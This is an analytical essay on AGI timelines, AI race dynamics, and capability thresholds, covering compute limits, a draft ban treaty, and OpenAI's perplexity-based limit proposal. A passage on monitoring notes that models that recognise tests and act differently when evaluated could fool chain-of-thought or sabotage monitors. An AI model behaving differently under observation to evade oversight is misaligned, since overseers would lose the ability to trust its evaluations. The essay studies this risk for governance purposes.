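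Even people who answer the same question disagree a great deal. In Adamczewski's raw figures for 2023, among researchers who gave the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, the middle 70 percent of answers ran from 4 percent to 75 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. The experts answered identical questions, so better definitions would reduce the differences between them only where they read the same words differently.

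### How a question is settled

A forecasting platform has to define the event in advance so that someone can later check whether it happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that the criteria have to be concrete and verifiable, so they cover less than most people mean by AGI. This probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys. It also means a question can resolve "yes" when few people would agree that AGI has arrived. A system that can't keep a company's accounts could satisfy Metaculus's weaker question if it writes decent small talk, passes a school mathematics exam and plays an old video game.

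Conversely, a very capable system may never satisfy the question because nobody bothers to test it on the Atari game. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) avoided this problem by basing its definition on a Metaculus question but asking when someone *develops* a system capable of passing a demanding Turing test, whether or not anyone runs the test or announces the result. That is closer to what most people want to know, but a company could have such a system for a year before any outsider could settle the question.

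Tests can also disappear or stop being useful while a question is open. Metaculus based the Turing test in its weaker question on the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer takes place, so whoever settles the question has to judge what would have won. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, much sooner than most AGI questions close. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time on METR's time-horizon benchmark, and the median expert said 2030. If METR replaces its tasks before then, as it may have to do to measure longer horizons, someone must decide whether a result on the new tasks counts.

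Questions about a single achievement aren't necessarily easier to settle. In 2025 the Institute's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and Claude's help sounds substantial in Alpöge's account of his proof. If acceptance by independent proof checkers is enough, the event happened in November 2026. If the Clay Institute must award the prize first, the question will stay open for at least two more years. A question that required AI to solve the problem alone might never get a clear answer, because Alpöge chose the approach.

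A panel can decide such cases without anyone having to foresee them, but its members may not agree. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, while 52.4 percent said reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. A panel divided like this would settle a majority question as "not yet", and might keep doing so for years while AI improved. The Forecasting Research Institute's question also runs until 2100, although the Institute launched the panel as a three-year project. Somebody would have to keep replacing its members for decades, and the answer could change with the membership.

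Forecasts about panels are also easy to misreport. An expert who predicts that 30 percent of a panel will describe AI progress as "rapid" isn't giving a 30 percent chance of rapid progress. The expert may be certain that progress will be slow and that 30 percent of the panel will wrongly call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a result of this kind as a plain probability, then corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected.

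### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI dates. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. To reduce the disagreement that comes from definitions, the review separates three stages that forecasters tend to mix up: a capability first exists, then widely used products include it, and later it measurably changes the economy or national security. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, manufacturing productivity took two to four decades to respond, though software spreads much faster than electric motors.

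The review also shows how easy it is to misreport the wording of a question. It says that full automation of labour in the AI Impacts survey requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. It also says that the survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from a different survey and is a far lower standard than the AI Impacts one, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft and the human authors checked it, but people writing without language models make similar mistakes.

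Sarma and colleagues' main advice to governments is to stop planning around any single date. They want officials to prepare for early AGI as military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a date would change under a different investment policy, because officials can't tell from a probability alone what any decision would achieve. Their other recommendations are independent checks on influential forecasting models, more frequent monitoring, and continuing evaluation of AI outside the companies that build it.

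Governments should also decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. Examples in the review include AI that completes several-week software projects without help and AI that "substantially" automates more than 50 percent of AI research. To use the second example, officials would first have to define "substantially". By Anthropic's ratings for August 2026, AI had already passed 50 percent if collaborating on the work is enough, but not if AI has to lead it.

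## Assessing a race with no agreed end

Governments that treat AI development as a race need to know when AGI might arrive, who is closest, what the winner gets, and when racing becomes too dangerous. In July 2025 President Trump wrote that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. His adviser David Sacks had warned that China would win if America hobbled itself with unnecessary regulations. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes both men, but neither remark describes an event that would end the race.

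Jan Krikke writes in Asia Times that the United States increasingly builds its strategy around AGI, a concept it cannot clearly define or reliably measure. This overstates the government's interest in AGI. According to TIME, Trump's AI Action Plan doesn't mention it, and Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, says most people in the administration think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. But "dominance" is an even vaguer finish line, because a country can have it one year and lose it the next.

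The argument that vague milestones make AI races hard to evaluate and govern combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others. The claims are that, without an agreed end point, nobody can tell who is ahead, whether coming first brings a lasting advantage, or when to stop, and that companies and governments can declare victory or raise the alarm whenever it suits them.

### Who is ahead

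In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how large it would be and how long it would last.

In the table, the leader depends on the measure. The figures for models and adoption come from *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that argues American policy pays too little attention to adoption.

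| End point | Who leads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First to automate AI research | Probably an American company, but it is unclear which | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research; OpenAI says it has built a research intern |
| Best model today | The United States | A lead of two to three months, according to The Cipher Brief |
| Widest use in the economy | Probably China | 54% of industrial robot installations worldwide; over 100 million daily users of one chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao |
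| Most computing power | Probably the United States | Five American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in 2025, according to TIME |

None of these answers is certain. Anthropic and OpenAI measure automation differently, and a company that automated its research in secret wouldn't appear in the table. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI. Spending on data centres doesn't measure how many chips are working. Chips also need electricity, and China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

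Still, people can say who is probably ahead once they choose a measure. They can't combine the four answers into one, and agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't change that, because a finance ministry would still care most about adoption and an army might care most about the best model. The choice of measure also affects whether a policy seems to have worked. The Cipher Brief's article argues that even if American export controls on chips have slowed the training of Chinese models, they haven't reduced China's advantage in putting AI to use. A government could therefore call the controls a success if it judges them by computing power, or a failure if it judges them by adoption.

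### What the winner gets

The main reason for racing to AGI is the belief that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage. TIME reports that officials think the first country to build AGI might be able to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal or steal its best-kept secrets. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern grants that the United States could well reach AGI a year or two before China, and asks what it would do next.

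A government that had AGI before China could hack China's AI programmes, or seek a United Nations ban on rival systems and approval to bomb the Chinese mainland. It could share or license the technology to China. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent until Chinese systems arrived. The first two options risk a war, the third gives away the lead, and the last lets China catch up. Gwern expects governments to prefer an easier stopgap to any of the drastic options. Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't help if the government had already rejected every workable plan.

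Gwern compares the AI race to the development of the atomic bomb. The United States started its project to get the bomb before Hitler, and continued after it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. American success then gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build its own bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking Moscow first, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but the US government was never going to do it.

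The comparison has a weakness, because AI, unlike a bomb, may speed up the research that improves it. Suppose one country is three months ahead when its research starts to go ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If the rival's research then speeds up just as much, the rival stays three months behind on the calendar but 30 months behind in capability. If AI makes progress only 1.8 times as fast, as METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply, the leader makes 5.4 months' worth of progress in those three months.

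The value of coming first depends on how much AI speeds up research and how easily rivals can copy the leader. A definition of AGI can't settle either question. Experts also disagree about how far AI will go. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if performance keeps improving predictably with scale, but that other researchers are more sceptical.

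Belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous even if it is wrong. The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by this belief would itself threaten American security. TIME describes an exercise in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out such a race. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan, and none of the players spent anything on safety research that turn. The game ended with an AI killing everyone. This ending is weak evidence about AI because the organisers wrote the rules on the assumption that AI is dangerous. The players' choices are a little more informative, though they come from a single game.

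Winning can also be defined by how AI turns out rather than by who builds it first. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that the point is to develop AI in a way that "makes it work for us rather than against us", which requires safety. By that standard, a country could reach AGI first and still lose, or two rivals could both win.

### Victory and alarm

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but there was no agreed test to check their claim against. Without one, it is also easy to warn that a rival is catching up. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to some of OpenAI's best, at what it said was a far lower price. That March OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked it to cut regulation.

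The claim suited OpenAI, but DeepSeek's model was real. Lehane could still have cited it if AGI had a precise definition, because he only had to say that a rival was catching up, not that anyone was close to a finish line. A claim of victory is easier to check because it is about something that has already happened. A definition with an independent certifier would therefore discourage false claims of victory more than false alarms.

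### A danger line that nobody can locate

Experiments from climate change research support the claim that nobody can say when to stop. Players pay into a common fund, and everyone loses money if the fund doesn't reach a threshold. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared groups who knew the threshold with groups who didn't know it exactly. They also varied whether players knew how much they would lose.

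An example with invented amounts shows why this matters. Ten players each have $10 to spend, plus another $20 that they lose if the group pays in too little. If everyone knows that the group needs $50, and a player expects the other nine to pay $5 each, it makes sense to pay $5 and save the $20. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, each extra dollar reduces the chance of a loss by one percentage point, which is worth 20 cents to the player who pays it and $2 to the group. Each player therefore does best by paying nothing, even though the group would do best if everyone paid in all $10.

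Not knowing the size of the loss is less of a problem. If the loss could be anything from $10 to $30, it averages $20, and paying $5 to avoid it is still a bargain.

The real players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Groups that knew the threshold almost always acted together to avoid the loss, even when they didn't know how large it would be. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate policy example, the dangerous concentration of carbon dioxide might lie anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Countries could recognise that 350 is the safest limit and still propose a higher one, pledge less than it requires, and then do less than they pledged, until the concentration passes 550.

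Players don't need to know the threshold exactly, though. If they know that it lies between $45 and $55 in the simple game, each dollar paid within that range reduces the risk by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth $2 to the player who pays, so paying makes sense as long as the others pay their share. The incentive disappears once the range is $20 wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether real groups have a similar dividing line, and found that their behaviour changes sharply around it. Countries may therefore be able to cooperate on AI while their experts still disagree, if the disagreement is small.

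Barrett and Dannenberg think their results apply equally to other dangerous thresholds, because they didn't tell the players that the game was about climate. But the threshold in the game is the point where harm occurs, while a definition of AGI doesn't show where AI becomes dangerous. If the main danger is a model that can break into power stations, people could agree on a test of general intelligence and still not know when to stop. The experiments therefore support finding out where the danger lies much more strongly than they support agreeing on what AGI means.

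AI companies are also more tempted to cross the line. A player who doesn't pay saves a few dollars, while a company that goes further than its rivals may gain a valuable product or, it hopes, win the race. Nobody knows the odds for where the threshold is in AI, whereas *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that the earlier experiments gave players those odds.

Results about an unknown threshold shouldn't be applied to uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which is a different problem. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) found that players who didn't know when they had to reach the target responded more to what others in their group did, and their behaviour became more polarised.

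The review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that players cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold at all. A government may therefore do some good by warning of danger ahead, even if it can't say where the danger begins.

A vague danger line causes more trouble for countries that plan to use force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which countries would deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. If two countries draw the line in different places, one could attack a project that the other believed was allowed. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium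 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China and finds that each side's best response is to sabotage the other. Root also finds that shared risks such as misuse could make cooperation possible.

### The curse of too much information

A more precise milestone would help rivals see how close each of them is, which could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple mathematical model.

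Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest

*c* − *s*

wins, so a team can make up for less skill by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

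The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams know nothing about their capabilities, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would slightly improve a team's chance but make a win less likely to turn out well, so neither team gains from it. Once the teams know their own capabilities, weak ones take more risks. For example, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25.

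When every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the stronger team is ahead by 0.4 and sets its safety at 0.5. The weaker team could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1. It would have only about a 10 percent chance of avoiding disaster, but it prefers that to letting the other team win. The stronger team can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.4, so that its rival would have to take no precautions to catch up. The stronger team then wins the race, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If its lead were 1 or more, it could choose complete safety and still win.

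Armstrong and his colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. A precise definition with published scores would remove much of that ignorance. If American and Chinese AI systems are only two or three months apart, the researchers' model of the race suggests that this is a bad time to tell both sides exactly how close they are.

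But the safest case in the table is no longer possible, because companies already publish test scores and compare themselves with their rivals. The realistic choice is between some information and more, and which is safer depends on the model's settings. With five teams, the risk is about 67 percent either way. With two teams, an enmity of 0.25 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk falls from 73 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

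In this model, reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With two teams, full information and a maximum capability of 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent. Beliefs about what the winner gets therefore matter a great deal, because a country that expects a rival's victory to be permanent has more reason to cut safety than one that expects to catch up within a year.

The model also leaves out agreements, although the paper notes that trust and coordination could help teams escape the race and that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, as part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Adding so many close competitors would probably be reckless in a pure race, but under an agreement, openness would let each side check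 that the others were complying.

### What a sharp line invites

A precise finish line can change how people behave as they approach it. If the first team to cross the line wins a large contract, a team that expects to cross it next month has a strong reason to skip a safety test that takes two months. If crossing the line brings restrictions, a company has a reason to stop just below it.

Suppose a rule applies once AI leads half of the tasks on a company's research list. Since the share depends on how finely the list divides the work, the company could stay under the limit by splitting up tasks that people still lead. It could also keep buying chips and saving up ideas while under the limit, then make a large advance as soon as it decided to cross it.

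The threshold game has a similar problem. Players who know that $50 is enough have no reason to pay $51. That is fine if the figure is right but disastrous if the group needs $52. A precise line encourages everyone to leave no margin for error, so a government that isn't sure where the danger begins should set the line well below its best guess.

Developers can also target the test itself by building software that helps a model with one benchmark but little else. Secret test questions would make this harder. A government could also require companies to report their results to an official evaluator but not to one another. This would address the problem in Armstrong's model, where information leads to more risk-taking only when competitors have it. This approach works less well between the United States and China, because no evaluator has authority over both, and each government would want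 to know how close the other was.

### Preparing without knowing the end

In September 2026, RAND published "Freedom of Action", a strategy for securing American advantage on "an uncertain path to superintelligence" (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND believes nobody knows enough about the next phase of AI to commit to one plan, so it wants the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open.

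It describes seven possible strategies. The United States could lead AI development and suppress its rivals, develop safe superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare for AI through voluntary commitments and independent evaluation. The United States could also seek a worldwide moratorium above specified thresholds, or halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. If everything else failed, it could build hardened, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive. The seventh strategy, acceleration, relies on markets and competition to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful.

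The choice depends on five unknowns.

| Unknown | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for acceleration is stronger |
| Can people and AI coexist stably? | Building advanced AI is more attractive | Restrain development or protect people in other ways |
| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperation is possible | Restraint requires coercion |
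| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense if America can keep the lead | No country can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Others can continue dangerous work |

Some preparations are useful whatever the answers are. RAND recommends better information about who has how much computing power, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. Verification, for example, would help with both a moratorium and a joint project with China. RAND also recommends investing in AI safety, modernising the security services and teaching more people about AI. Clark thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

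The approach makes sense as long as the options stay open, but some will expire. A moratorium gets harder to enforce as more countries learn to build advanced AI. Some options also conflict. China might hesitate to join a shared project with a country that was preparing to destroy foreign AI programmes. The United States can prepare without knowing the end point, but two of the seven strategies restrict development above a threshold. Somebody has to define that threshold, and the point at which AI becomes too dangerous is one of the five unknowns.

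Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy depends even less on a definition. In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that he and Frelinger are "not particularly wedded to a specific definition of AGI", because most of their argument applies to any advanced AI. The strategy draws on the ways the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry. It aims to deter conflict over AI and to make American AI development resilient enough to continue through disruption. If data centres could survive an attack, neither side would gain much by striking first. But a country could then no longer rely on sabotage to stop a rival's project that had become truly dangerous.

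### A race without a finish

Some critics think the race has no end, so trying to define one better is a mistake. The Cipher Brief's article argues that AI develops continuously and has no threshold that brings a decisive, let alone permanent, advantage. Krikke compares AI to electricity, which nobody owns and which changed economies through decades of engineering and adaptation. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* calls the competition a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI. On this view, governments should worry less about who builds the best model and more about training workers, supplying electricity and helping businesses use AI.

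The short American lead supports this view, since a country can hardly dominate the world with an advantage that lasts two or three months. But that lead dates from a period when AI probably hadn't sped up research much more than twofold. If AI speeds it up tenfold, the history of electricity will be a poor guide. Krikke also says that AI reasons shallowly in unfamiliar situations, a claim that is harder to defend now that Astra can learn new games without instructions. But his economic argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even a very capable model adds little to an economy that doesn't use it.

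AI models may cross dangerous thresholds, such as becoming able to hack into power stations, even if no country can "win" the AI race. Detecting such abilities early is more important if the strategy is to spread AI as widely as possible. People have downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. If somebody discovered a dangerous ability in a model this widespread, Alibaba couldn't take back the copies.

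## Writing a threshold that a rule can use

A government that wants to act before a dangerous model spreads needs something it can measure while the developer is still building the model. Legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computing used in training. In November 2026, OpenAI instead proposed measuring how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic started an experiment with waiting periods.

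### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a typical language model, a good approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer chooses both figures before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the model will cross a threshold.

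The European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier models both set thresholds for training compute, and both allow developers to cross them. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold with revenue of more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework.

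A count of operations doesn't show what a model can do. It works as a substitute only while more capable models need more computing, and better training methods keep changing how much they need. If efficiency triples each year, the capability that took 10^25 operations costs

10^25 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model and stay far below the EU's threshold. At tenfold a year, the highest of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues used, the same capability would cost only 10^23.

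Lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods would cover many harmless models, because not everyone who uses 10^24 operations has the best methods. If the threshold stays at 10^25, more companies will cross it with unremarkable models as chips get cheaper, while the most efficient developers can build dangerous models below it. The EU has partly prepared for this. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a risky model below it, and a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception. California has told a state department to review its law's definitions every year.

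Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model. OpenAI's o3 cost about a hundred times as much per task in one mode as in another, and a company can get better answers by spending more on each task, without any more training.

### Limits for a ban on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on something that no inspector could recognise in advance. MIRI's draft international agreement, published in November 2025, would instead ban activities that inspectors can measure. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers could train models only under monitoring. Anyone with chips whose combined computing power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a registered facility.

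The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. A cluster just small enough to avoid registration would therefore need about five years to reach 10^24. But it could reach 10^22 in under three weeks, so inspectors might miss small runs they were supposed to monitor.

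MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. Without this restriction, if efficiency tripled every year, a run of less than 10^22 FLOP could match the capability of a 10^24 FLOP run after a little over four years. This restriction would be the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can find a better algorithm without buying chips, so governments would have to watch people as well as data centres.

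Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which was far from superintelligent, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or twenty times the proposed limit. The limit is so low because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, and a treaty can't be tightened after someone has built it. Under the draft, a country that thinks superintelligence is decades away would make a large sacrifice, giving up useful models now to avoid a danger it doesn't expect soon. Stating the limit as a number of operations makes the ban enforceable, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about whether the ban is worth that sacrifice.

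### Counting wrong guesses

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that is closer to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how good the predictions are on text that the developer kept out of training. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

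log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *P*₁ + log *P*₂ + … + log *P*ₙ).

Here *N* (the small *n* in the last term) is the number of tokens in the test, and each *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their natural logarithms are about −0.11, −0.69 and −1.61, so the log-perplexity is 0.80. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

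OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the main values, and its third column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the right token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | New ability, according to OpenAI |
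|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

An improvement from 40 to 47 percent compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the correct text about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 gives it.

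Pachocki believes that pretraining creates most of a model's underlying ability and that later training brings it out. His best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the model at 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly, with many fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. These would make compute thresholds obsolete very quickly, because developers would need far fewer operations to reach the same ability. Better models would still have lower perplexity, regardless of who or what found the improvements.

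He therefore wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that he expects new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70 but isn't proposing that range as the limit. He hasn't proposed a number for the limit.

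International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. A usable milestone might require a monitor to find at least 190 of 200 acts of sabotage that an outside evaluator has hidden among 10,000 tasks, while raising no more than 100 false alarms. Even this might not be enough, because Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, and a model that behaves differently in tests could make a monitor seem more reliable than it is.

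### Four weaknesses and a fifth

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity himself, which Mint's *Explained* quotes.

Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. A company that trains its models mostly on medical records would look weak when tested on OpenAI's code, even if its models were better than OpenAI's at designing drugs.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. A limit on perplexity would stop a model that predicts code very well, even if the model couldn't attack a power station. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a lower score doesn't guarantee more accurate answers, because perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. On ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 every time gets all ten right and has a log-perplexity of 0.60. A model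 that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.40 on the tenth gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.14.

The third weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable but doesn't lower their perplexity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's graph, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain test of human-level ability. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could probably still have built almost everything up to GPT-5.2, but not the larger GPT-4.5.

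Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. If that floor is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what remains. If the floor is 0.50, the same two steps remove a third and then a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. A series of limits spaced 0.05 apart could therefore let developers make a larger leap in intelligence at each step.

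David Manheim raises another objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are usually easier to predict, so the same text produces a lower score per token. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking.

| Results on the same 1,000 bytes of text | Model A | Model B |
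|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total for the text | 200 | 208 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.300 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the developer of model B would have to stop while the developer of model A could continue, even though model A predicts the text better. Lambert notes more generally in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing a model's vocabulary size is enough to lower its perplexity.

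The advantage is easy to remove by dividing the total by the number of bytes. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard. Manheim accepts that the wording leaves room for an adjustment, but he objects that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave their rivals to explain why it needs changing to be fair. His objection to how OpenAI introduced the idea seems reasonable, but it isn't a reason to reject a version that uses bytes.

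Cheating is a harder problem. According to Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026), Pachocki considers perplexity difficult to embellish, whereas companies can train models specifically for ordinary benchmarks. But a company trying to stay within a limit would want its model to look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, expects a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about, for example by leaving the sort of code used in the test out of the training data. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial on a known test text, though he thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. An evaluator could make manipulation harder by choosing several kinds of text and keeping them secret.

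### What other researchers and developers made of it

Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. He thinks that it misses "at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining, but that trends within one company's models would be useful even before anyone can compare companies. He adds that the score's drop to 0.76 may not have caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, because many other things about OpenAI's models improved at the same time. The graph may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out because the test text is small.

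Two people at METR responded favourably. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that it was exactly the right metric but thought it a better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This is a strong point in Pachocki's favour, since a perplexity limit doesn't need updating each time someone finds a way to train the same model with fewer operations.

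Stein-Perlman would still prefer limits on computing power. A company that stops at a perplexity limit can keep improving its algorithms. If it resumes, or if someone steals the algorithms, several years of progress could arrive at once. Capping the computing available for all AI work would also slow that research. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to go past a limit. Manheim goes further and would start by halting all training until there are agreed rules.

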